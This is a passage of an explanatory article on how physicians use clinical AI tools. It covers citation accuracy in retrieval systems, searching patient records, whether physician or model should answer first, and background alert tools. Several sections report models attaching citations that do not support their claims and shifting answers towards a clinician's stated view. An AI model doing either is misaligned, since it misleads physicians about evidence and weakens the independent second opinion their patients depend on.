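Guidelines also contain bad citations. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a small citation-checking model over about 57,000 guideline statements, comparing each with the title and abstract of the article it cited. The model flagged about 5% as contradicted by their source. Two reviewers checked 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed 32, which suggests that 1–2% of guideline citations contradict the statements they are attached to. A retrieval system that quotes such a guideline accurately will repeat the error.

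A simple system searches with the physician's own words, while CORA has a model plan the search. The model chooses which collections to search and can split the question into two or three narrower ones. For the pregnant woman, it might search once for antibiotics for bladder infections and once for drug safety in early pregnancy. If the physician forgets to mention the pregnancy, later steps are unlikely to correct the omission.

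The system then converts the query into a vector as well and ranks the passages, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the query's vector and p is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

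A high score means that two texts are about similar things, but the passage may still not apply to the patient. A passage recommending three days of trimethoprim for bladder infections in women would match the question closely, but it would be meant for women who are not pregnant. Physicians usually avoid trimethoprim in early pregnancy because it interferes with folate.

An answer can also be wrong for the country where the physician works. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries put standard questions to OpenEvidence, each time stating where they worked. Its answers agreed better with management guidelines for searches from the United States than for those from elsewhere. The clinicians rated the answers themselves and there were only 80 ratings, so the result points to a possible problem but doesn't reliably measure its size.

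Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, measured how often retrieval fails. Medical experts examined the 16 top-ranked passages for each of 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US licensing exam. Only 22% of the passages supported anything that a correct answer had to include, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did. Retrieval was worse for the exam-style questions, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the dense detail in their case histories. A physician who pastes a patient's whole history into the search box may have the same problem.

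A basic system answers from whatever it finds. CORA's planning model first checks whether the retrieved passages contain enough to answer the question. If they don't, it identifies what is missing and searches for it, for up to three rounds in all. A ranking program then picks the ten best passages. This method works only if the planning model detects the gaps. For example, it may judge a passage about bladder infections in pregnancy sufficient even if the passage doesn't mention the first three months.

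Kim and colleagues tested a simpler version of the same idea. They filtered out irrelevant passages and searched again using the model's first answer as the query. On one set of difficult exam questions, Llama 3.1, a small model, scored 12 points higher with this method than without retrieval, and GPT-4o scored 3.4 points higher. GPT-4o gained nothing on three easier sets, where it already scored well.

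Finally, the model writes the answer and cites its sources. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* compares three ways of doing this with a patient's notes. The model can cite as it writes, add citations after writing, or answer only from sentences selected beforehand. Adding citations afterwards seems the most likely to produce citations that don't support the answer, because the model has to find sources for claims it has already written.

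A model may cite irrelevant passages even when it has been given relevant ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question. Its statements were true 97.1% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and still 95.2% of the time when they cited an irrelevant one. Presumably the model had learned most of these facts in training and attached a passage that didn't contain them. A physician who checks such a citation will find no support for a true statement.

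Retrieval did not make the answers more accurate either. Without it, 68% of GPT-4o's answers were free of factual errors, compared with about 62% with it. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages.

### What retrieval added in the CORA study

Chanda and colleagues tested five models with and without CORA's passages on two sets of dermatology questions. The first set had 4,855 multiple-choice questions from existing exam collections. CORA searched the guidelines and the textbook for these, and within three rounds it found enough evidence for only 2,207 (45.5%). The second set had 998 open questions from case reports that first became public in 2025 or later, after all five models had been trained, so none of the models could have memorised them. For these, CORA searched older case reports and found enough evidence for 437 (43.8%).

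| Model | Gain on exam questions (points) | Gain on new case reports (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 | 1.4 | 10.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.9 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 8.6 | 22.7 |

Retrieval helped weak models most. On the exam questions, Gemma 3 rose from 76.9% to 85.5%, while GPT-5 went from 92.7% to 93.0%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. On the new case reports, GPT-5 went from 77.1% to 80.5%. The larger gains on the case reports are consistent with retrieval helping most with material a model hasn't seen. But the case questions also required a written answer and drew on a different collection, so novelty may not explain the whole difference.

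These gains cover only the questions for which CORA rated its evidence sufficient. A physician can't know in advance which questions those are, and judging by these results, more than half of her questions would not be among them. A bigger collection might help, but a tool also needs to alert her when its search has failed.

Retrieval therefore adds little accuracy on familiar questions for a model as strong as GPT-5. Chanda and colleagues aimed to show only that CORA was no worse than the model alone, because they argued that citations are valuable in themselves. That argument depends on what physicians do with the citations.

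### How 46 physicians used the citations

The second half of the study tested this on 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, 20 of them with at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 of the exam questions, making 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer, written by Llama 4, with the passages it cited. She rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and could then change her own. Chanda and colleagues told the physicians to judge support separately from whether they thought the answer was right. They also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a source's reputation could not sway the ratings.

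The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Judging from these counts, CORA's answer was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians with CORA again scored below the model alone.

The physicians judged 60.6% of the cited passages supportive. For 80.2% of the questions that three physicians rated, a majority found at least one supportive passage. CORA answered 92.9% of those questions correctly, compared with 65.8% of the rest, so apparent support was a useful sign that an answer was right.

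It was also closely tied to whether physicians took the advice. The next table uses each physician's own ratings.

| The physician's view of the citations | CORA right, physician first wrong: switched to CORA's answer | CORA wrong, physician first right: kept her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
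| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

The columns give the rates of accepting correct advice and resisting incorrect advice. Both are about 64% overall, but they differ sharply depending on whether physicians saw support for the advice. Physicians who saw support accepted most of both the correct and the incorrect advice. Those who saw none resisted nearly all the incorrect advice but also rejected two-thirds of the correct advice.

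Chanda and colleagues emphasise the 8 in 23. They argue that a citation on the right topic that doesn't establish the answer may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes a wrong answer look checked. The correct advice that physicians rejected deserves as much attention. When the physicians saw no support for CORA's answer, and either they or CORA were right but not both, CORA was right in 50 of 75 decisions. The physicians failed to correct their answer in 33 of those 50, more than twice the 15 right answers they lost to wrong advice that seemed supported. A missing citation is therefore a reason to look further before assuming the answer is wrong.

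The study doesn't establish that the citations caused any of this. It didn't randomly assign supportive or unsupportive citations, and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who had already changed her mind to agree with that answer may have rated the passages more generously as a result. Individual passages were also hard to judge, and the physicians agreed only modestly about them.

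The groups are also small. The 34.8% is based on 23 decisions, with a margin of error from about 17% to 53%. The study is a preprint and covers only multiple-choice questions in one specialty. No group received CORA's answers without citations or simply searched a textbook, so some of the 11.8-point gain may come from having a second chance to think. Trials that deliberately plant errors, covered in a later section, give better evidence of how well physicians resist them.

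Chanda and colleagues also state that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. This is too strong as a general rule, because an outdated guideline can fully support an answer that is now wrong, and a trial in adults can support a dose that is wrong for a child. A physician who confirms that the source says what the answer claims therefore still has to check that the source is current and applies to the patient.

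### Citations in the tools physicians use

Models that answer from memory still produce many false references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* asked the model for references on American orthopaedic guidelines and found that 49.34% had entirely correct bibliographic details. The study did not test whether the papers were relevant, so the share of reliable references could be lower.

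Jin and colleagues tested whether citations supported the claims they were attached to. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 for cited answers to 40 medical questions, in several citation styles and without giving them any passages. In the styles most common in medicine, between 61% and 83% of the citations matched a real article, but about half of GPT-5's real articles did not support the claim. When they asked for PubMed numbers, the codes that identify papers in the main medical database, every number led to a real article, but 86% of GPT-5's articles did not support the claim. For example, a claim about skin moisturisers led to a paper on imaging in keyhole surgery. The figures for support are rough, because they come from a model that reads only titles and abstracts and is right only about three-quarters of the time on this kind of question. Still, a working link from a model that hasn't searched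 is very weak evidence for the claim it accompanies.

Tools that search the medical literature before answering have largely solved the problem of invented papers. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in reply to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found three with attribution errors. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of eleven early studies, also reports no fabricated citations, though accuracy varied in complex cases. Lotan and colleagues did not check whether the references supported the tool's claims.

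In a larger study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians judged pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions that other physicians had put to OpenEvidence. The physicians compared OpenEvidence with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence did better on all five criteria. Its lead was largest on the quality of its sources, where its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 39 percentage points.

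But in the main analysis the physicians saw the answers without their citations, so they judged the sources largely by what the prose suggested about them. The results were similar in a smaller group who did see the citations. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed barely more than chance would predict on which was easier to verify. OpenEvidence also supplied the questions and sent out the surveys. The study provides reasonable evidence that physicians like the tool's answers, but little evidence on whether the citations support those answers.

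OpenEvidence's own labels also don't show whether an answer reports its sources correctly. The company's *Why Was This Source Cited?* says that the reference list highlights sources that are highly relevant, new or from top journals. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the company added a grade for the certainty of the cited literature in July 2026. A physician may well want to know that a paper is a large trial in a leading journal, but a model can misreport such a trial as easily as a small one.

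Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, often cite pages that do not support their statements. They are not a clinical tool, but many physicians use ordinary search engines at work. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that cited them. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was on none of the cited pages.

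In this study, an overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its statements matched their sources. That is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding about GPT-4o but not with the CORA study, where supported answers were right much more often than unsupported ones. The difference may be because CORA was instructed to answer only from its passages, so a lack of support was a sign that something had gone wrong. It isn't such a sign when a model answers mostly from memory and attaches links afterwards. The studies also measured support in different ways, so this explanation remains a guess. Still, physicians shouldn't assume that citation support indicates accuracy equally well in every tool.

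### Searching a patient's record

Hospitals increasingly let physicians ask a model questions about a patient's record. Searching a record is harder in some ways than searching the literature. A long record can contain thousands of notes, and clinicians often copy old text into new ones, so a finding from 2021 may appear in a note dated 2025. The answer may also be spread over several admissions.

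*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from the records of 68 patients at Stanford, with a median of 400 notes per patient. A model generated questions that a physician might ask when admitting the patient, along with answers made up of separate facts from earlier notes. Physicians checked the questions and answers, and 508 questions were kept. The researchers scored nine models by fact recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer.

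Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result, 0.78, when given as many of the most recent notes as would fit in its input, but it still left out about a fifth of the facts. The models invented facts much less often than they omitted them. In a sample of 50 questions, 99.2% of the facts in their answers were faithful to the record.

Omissions are harder to spot than inventions, because everything in the answer is true. When asked about the history of pancreatitis in a patient with stomach pain, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported two episodes linked to alcohol, in December 2020 and May 2022. It left out admissions in June and August 2022, when the patient's lipase, a blood marker of pancreatitis, was normal. Those admissions might have led the physician to consider another cause. If the answer had cited a note for each episode, she could have found both citations accurate and still missed the later admissions.

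The fact recall score probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Many of the questions have several acceptable answers, and when Cahoon and colleagues counted whichever one suited the model best, recall rose by an average of 0.12, though the models still omitted facts. The score also gives a trivial fact the same weight as a vital one.

Retrieving passages by similarity matched or beat giving the model all the recent notes, while using 69% less text. In one case, it found a 2019 lung function test showing severe obstruction that the other method had missed. But with every method, recall was lower when the answer was spread over several admissions, and the gap was widest, at 0.20, when the model ran its own repeated searches. Overall, those searches did no better than a single similarity search. CORA's repeated searching may therefore help less in patient records than it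 appears to in dermatology texts, although the model in Cahoon and colleagues' study could search only by keyword.

A record can also exceed the model's input limit. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama 3.1 answered 96.4% of questions correctly on the shortest quarter of the records and 93.8% on the longest quarter. A model adapted for Finnish scored 92.6% on the shortest quarter but only 6.2% on the longest, where the records exceeded its input limit. The two groups also contained different patients and questions, but those differences can hardly explain so large a drop. A hospital needs to know its own tool's limit and what the tool does when a record exceeds it.

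A model can answer some questions, such as a request for the last three potassium results, by querying a database instead of reading the notes. In *FHIRPath-QA* (Frew, Bheda and Tripp, 2026), models wrote such queries in a standard language for health records, and the database returned the answers. One model, o4-mini, had a failure rate of 9% on clinicians' questions with this method, compared with 36% when the data was retrieved first and the model read it. The method works only for information stored in fixed fields, such as test results and prescriptions, so it would not have found the pancreatitis admissions if only the notes described them.

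For patient records, a physician needs to check for missing information as well as wrong information. If a diagnosis depends on how often something has happened, she can look through the list of admissions herself or ask the model about each one separately. If an answer cites a note, she should also check when the event happened, since the date on the note may only show when someone copied the text.

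### Checking one citation

In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, US and Dutch physicians describe checking a model's answers by comparing them with what they already know, rereading them, or challenging the model with further questions. One physician uses a tool that lists its sources, and looks at which ones it chose. A Dutch physician said, "you have to use your own gut". Physicians who check this way will notice an answer that looks odd, but they won't reliably notice when a plausible sentence cites a respectable paper that doesn't support it.

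Software can help check citations. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes splitting an answer into single claims, then checking and correcting each one against its source. Automatic checkers such as Jin and colleagues' model still make too many mistakes to be relied on to approve a citation, but they can flag suspicious ones.

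*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about any citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the situation where someone wants to use it. The procedure below builds on these questions. No physician has time to follow it for every citation, so she should reserve it for claims that would change what she does.

Suppose a patient waiting for a total knee replacement asks whether leg exercises before the operation will help her recover. The tool replies that physical function "improved at 12 weeks postsurgery with preoperative lower extremity exercise" and cites a randomised pilot study. Jin and colleagues found this sentence and its citation in a published guideline.

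1. **Rewrite the claim so that it could be false.** The tool's sentence doesn't say what the improvement is measured against. The patient needs to know whether people who exercise before surgery report better physical function 12 weeks afterwards than people who don't.

2. **Open the source and confirm that it is the right paper.** The title, authors and year should match the citation. In this case the study exists and is about exercise before knee replacement, so it passes. Anyone who stops here will come away with the wrong answer.

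3. **Find the result that would make the claim true.** The physician should look for a specific sentence or table on the same outcome at the same time. The abstract reports that the differences between the groups' changes over time were small and not statistically significant for the other secondary outcomes, which include physical function. It adds that the exercise brought no lasting benefit in the 12 weeks after surgery. The source therefore contradicts the claim. One way to miss this is to look only at the exercise group. Most people function better once they have recovered from a knee replacement, so that group's scores could rise even if the exercise did nothing.

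4. **Check whether the study applies to this patient.** If the paper had supported the claim, the physician would still need to compare the participants' age, health and exercise programme with her patient's, and to look for newer trials or guidelines. If the tool had cited a guideline, she would check its date and country, and whether the recommendation has exceptions elsewhere in the document.

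5. **Decide what the citation is worth.** It may support the claim fully, support part of it, cover only the same topic, or contradict it. Here it contradicts the claim, so the physician shouldn't repeat the claim to her patient. But she shouldn't tell her that exercise is useless either, because a pilot study is usually too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. She needs a larger trial or a systematic review, and should check the key result in the same way.

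## Deciding who answers first and who reviews

A physician checking a model's citation may have already formed her own answer to the question, or she may have only the model's. This depends on who answers first, who reviews, and what the reviewer knows by then. The order matters because a first answer tends to influence later judgements, an effect called anchoring. Physicians are prone to anchoring, and language models show a similar tendency to shift their answers towards an opinion included with the question.

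### Five orders of work

| Order | What the reviewer has to go on | Likely anchoring | Physician's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician first, model second | The model receives the case and usually the physician's answer | The model's answer shifts towards hers, and she may cling to her own | A full work-up plus a review |
| Model first, physician second | The physician has the case and the model's answer | Her answer shifts towards the model's | Possibly a little less than answering first |
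| Both separately, then a comparison | Each starts from the case alone, and the physician then compares the answers | Little before the comparison | A full work-up plus a comparison |
| Model drafts, physician signs | The physician has the draft, and its source if she opens it | Her attention stays on what the draft includes | Less than doing the task herself, unless she checks everything |
| Model checks in the background | The model receives whatever the physician has typed | She may take the absence of an alert as approval | Seconds, unless an alert appears |

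The orders also differ in how well the physician can own the answer, meaning that she can give the patient reasons she has worked out or tested herself. This is easiest when she commits to an answer before seeing the model's. A background check mostly preserves her ownership, because the plan is already hers. If the model answers first, she can't easily tell afterwards whether she would have reached the same conclusion alone. Owning the answer is hardest when she signs a draft about a patient she has never spoken to. These comparisons are judgements, because none of the trials below measured ownership directly.

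### Physician first or model first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the first two orders. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone had done far better than physicians with access to it. Everett's team suspected that the physicians had needed a better way of working with the model, so they wrote a long prompt that made GPT-4 compare its reasoning with the clinician's. The model listed the possible diagnoses in a table, with who had proposed each one and the evidence for and against it. The clinician could then argue with the model before giving a final answer.

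Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine and just over half still in training, had an hour to answer up to six of the vignettes from the 2024 trial. In the AI-first arm, 27 physicians pasted the case into the model, read its answer and then wrote their own. In the AI-second arm, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources. They then pasted the case and their answers into the model, read its response, and kept or revised their answers.

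Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when the model came after their first answer, and 85% when the model came first. The model alone scored 87% in the main analysis, though the abstract gives 90%. The 75% is the score for the first answers in the AI-second arm, so some of that arm's 7-point gain might have come from looking at the case twice.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first arm scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most. That difference is statistically significant but imprecise, with a range of 1 to 16 points. Physicians also took longer when they answered first, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631. When Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not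 followed the instructions, the time difference grew from about one minute to a minute and a half.

If anything, these results favour letting the model go first, but the trial planted no errors in the model's answers. When a model scores 87%, being pulled towards its answers will usually raise a physician's score. It would lower the score on cases where the model is wrong, and an average doesn't show how often that happened. Advice did harm some answers in the AI-second arm, where scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the model's response and fell in 12.

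A physician who answers first risks becoming attached to her answer. In the nephrology trial and the study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians who had answered first rejected much of the correct advice they received. Neither study had a group in which the model answered first, so the order may not be why they rejected it.

Everett and colleagues credit their prompt for gains that the 2024 trial did not find. This is plausible, because unassisted physicians scored about the same in both trials, as did the model alone. But only 8% of the newer trial's participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in 2024, so experience with these tools may explain some of the improvement.

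### When the model's answer shifts towards the physician's

Everett and colleagues also checked whether the model's answers had moved towards the clinicians'. The model's list included all three of the physician's own diagnoses in 14 of 29 sampled AI-second cases, but in only 1 of 29 matching AI-first cases. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 15 AI-second cases and 7 AI-first cases. The sample is small, but physicians in the AI-first arm had read the model's list before writing theirs, which should have increased the overlap in that arm. Explicit instructions to the model to disregard the physician's answers when forming its own didn't always work.

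*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a later simulation, tested 21 models with and without a clinician's view of the case. All 21 put the correct diagnosis among their top three more often when given an expert's view, and less often when given a misleading one, than when given neither. Physicians who are wrong therefore get a worse second opinion than those who are right, even though they need a good one more.

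A model's agreement with a physician's objection is also weak evidence that the objection is right, because a model tuned towards agreement may accept wrong objections too. One physician in the trial correctly objected to the model's statement that a patient had a fever, since the temperature was only 99.6°F (37.6°C), and the model's reply immediately accepted the correction.

Neither arm of the trial kept both opinions independent. In the AI-first arm the physician had seen the model's answer, and in the AI-second arm the model had received the physician's. A physician can get closer to independence by writing down her own answer, giving the model only the case in a new conversation, and then comparing the two answers. In Zöller and colleagues' study, physicians and models answered separately, but a formula combined their answers, so the study did not test how well a physician would compare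 them. Her summary of the case can reveal her opinion even if it leaves out her diagnosis, because she chooses which findings to include, which makes the original record a better starting point.

### Signing what the model has drafted

Google tested a system called g-AMIE that interviews the patient first, and a physician must approve its advice before the patient receives any (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). The interview takes place by text, and a second program checks each of the system's replies and removes any diagnosis or treatment advice. The system then writes a clinical note and a message to the patient. The physician sees the conversation, the note and the message side by side. She can edit the note and the message, then approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

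Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison with g-AMIE, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors and wrote drafts under the same restrictions. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed all the drafts without knowing who had written them. The right diagnosis came first in 81.7% of g-AMIE's drafts, 63.3% of those by the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 53.3% of those by the early-career physicians. Physicians don't normally take a history while withholding every opinion, so these gaps are a poor guide to ordinary practice.

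The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message in 93.3% of scenarios, with or without edits. Across all three groups, they thought about 40% of the sections they read needed clinically significant changes. But when other physicians compared the notes before and after editing, the edits had improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 6.7% of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. Edits to the human drafts improved the diagnoses in 17% to 20% of scenarios. This difference may be partly because a good draft has more room to get worse.

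Review worked better for errors of fact. The system's notes misreported the conversation about as often as the clinicians' notes did, and Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected these errors. A physician who signs a draft may therefore be good at noticing that it lists a symptom the patient never mentioned, but much worse at improving a diagnosis someone else has already worked out.

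Reviewing took about 40% less of the physician's time than a full consultation by text, although the consultation times come from an earlier study. Reviewers still found it hard work, partly because the notes were long. They were told to act as if they would be responsible for the patient, but they could not ask the patient a quick question. In interviews, they said they wanted more flexible ways to make contact. A physician who has a small doubt and cannot contact the patient must either approve advice she isn't sure of or send the patient for another consultation.

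*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a more cautious arrangement, in which real patients chatted with AMIE, the system g-AMIE is based on, up to five days before a clinic visit. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it. The clinic's physician could read the transcript but still saw the patient in person, so she could ask her own questions. However, the live supervision takes physician time that g-AMIE was designed to save.

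### Alerts during real visits

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' decisions in the background (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Most of its users are clinical officers, who are not physicians and have three years of training and a year's internship. Whenever a clinician finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o checks everything entered so far and returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a window that she must read and acknowledge, though she can then leave her decision unchanged.

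The timing of the check mattered a great deal. An earlier version ran only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By that point the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

The first study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where about half the clinicians had AI Consult. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. For treatment, that means errors in roughly 50 of every 100 visits instead of 57. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

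The tool did little to improve diagnosis and treatment in its first month, when clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then made it faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% among those without it, for whom the model ran silently. Clinicians with the tool also triggered red alerts in fewer visits, down from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they were learning from it.

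The raters found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the last check on the treatment came back green. Some of these errors are debatable, because the raters often disagreed about what counted as one, but a clinician who treats green as approval will miss real mistakes.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better with the tool. Their randomised trial covered 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. They counted treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower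 with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes as appropriate more often when clinicians had the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre with staff on the trial, put this result in the headline of its announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

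Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of alerts and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6%. As in the nephrology trial, clinicians seem to have lost more by disregarding good advice than by following bad advice. The trial added no incentives to act on alerts, which may have kept the tool's effect small. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

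A model that checks a clinician's work in the background can also prompt an examination that it cannot do itself, such as listening to a patient's heart with a stethoscope. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credits AI Consult with helping her find a heart murmur in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

### One patient, two orders

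In one of its notes, g-AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, as less likely. Suppose the patient has also had a fever and vomiting for two days, and the model's draft diagnoses a stomach infection and advises rest and fluids at home.

If the physician reads only the draft note, she will see nothing that conflicts with a stomach infection. She can catch the error by reading the conversation, in which the patient mentions pain on the right side. She can also catch it if the draft says gallbladder disease is unlikely because the patient has no such pain, and she checks that claim. Reviewers in Google's study often deleted this sort of reasoning to shorten the notes, which would remove the clue for the next clinician. If she approves the message, the next chance to catch the error may not come until the patient gets worse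 at home.

If the physician answers first, she reads the conversation or speaks to the patient, then writes down cholecystitis and orders an ultrasound. When she opens the model's answer, she can see that it differs from hers without reading it closely. She then looks for the reason and finds that the model left out the pain.

Now suppose the physician misses the pain because she is typing when the patient mentions it. Answering first protects the patient much less in this case. If the physician sends the model only her summary, which leaves out the pain, the model can't point out what she missed. If she adds that she suspects a stomach infection, the model becomes more likely to agree with her. To catch her error, the model needs the original conversation without her diagnosis.

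### Matching the order to the question

For a difficult diagnosis, it is probably best for the physician and the model to answer separately and for the physician to then compare the answers. None of these trials showed that this produces more right answers than letting the model answer first, and the trend in Everett and colleagues' trial slightly favored the model going first. The main advantages of answering separately are that the physician will notice disagreements and can explain her own answer. The hospital can also compare her first and final answers to see how often she accepts good advice and resists bad advice. This takes her perhaps an extra minute or so per case. She gains little if she dismisses most disagreements, so when the answers differ, she should go back to the record or the patient.

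It works well for the model to answer first when the physician has no opinion yet, for example about the dose of an unfamiliar drug or an early list of possible diagnoses. She has no independent judgement to protect, and she can check the answer against a source or by examining the patient.

Having the model write the first draft suits histories, summaries and letters, where the physician can compare the text with its source. It is a weaker choice for diagnosis and treatment, because reviewers' edits in Google's study rarely improved g-AMIE's diagnoses. A physician who is responsible for a treatment plan should decide on the plan first and then have the model write it up.

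Background checks suit large numbers of routine visits, in which a clinician wouldn't think to ask for help. The best evidence from real care comes from Penda, but the clinicians there were clinical officers rather than physicians. Physicians have more training and may make fewer of the errors that the tool catches, so a larger share of the alerts might waste their time.

There is too little evidence to choose an order on safety grounds. That would require a trial that tested several orders on the same cases and included deliberately wrong model answers, and none of these studies did that. They also used models that are now old (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash). With a stronger model, letting it answer first would presumably look better on average, but the physician would get less practice at catching the remaining errors.

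Sometimes the hospital can't decide who answers first, because the patient has already asked a model. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long experiment with more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a public hospital in China, in which only some physicians' patients could use a chatbot before the visit. Access to the chatbot shifted patients' care toward its advice. A physician who wants to form her own view should take the history before she asks what the chatbot recommended.

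## Noticing a wrong answer and resisting it

A physician has to notice that a model's answer is wrong before she can resist it. The trials that compared whether the physician or the model should answer first could not measure how often physicians notice wrong answers, because the researchers planted no errors in the advice. A team in Lahore, Pakistan, ran two trials with planted errors. Separate experiments tested whether experience corrects misplaced trust by showing 223 physicians a series of patients whose cases contradicted an AI system's labels.

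### Why a reviewer misses errors

A model's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones, so physicians can't identify them by style. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, some trainee general practitioners in Germany said that fluent, plausible wording could sway them. Three recalled a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluency itself causes the problem but found no study that tested this directly. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Citations can have a similar effect. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians resisted wrong advice only about a third of the time when it seemed to have a source.

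Rare errors are hard to catch because checking so seldom finds one. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a careful check takes two minutes. A physician who checks every answer will find nothing wrong in about 19 of every 20, and will spend an average of 40 minutes checking for each error she could find. After a few weeks, most people would check less carefully.

Time pressure makes automation bias worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained the bias as a problem of attention. People are most likely to skip their own check when they have a lot else to think about. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that hospitals often bring in AI tools to reduce clinicians' workload, but clinicians may have to review the output less carefully to get that benefit.

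A reviewer who hasn't formed her own answer can't be alerted by a disagreement with the model's. But forming one protects her only if she doesn't make the same mistake as the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a tool that suggested diagnoses while physicians were still talking to the patient. When its suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases, and physicians who didn't see it gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47. The difference could be due to chance. Because physicians often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion, agreement with a wrong answer is often a shared mistake rather than deference.

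### Errors planted in half the cases

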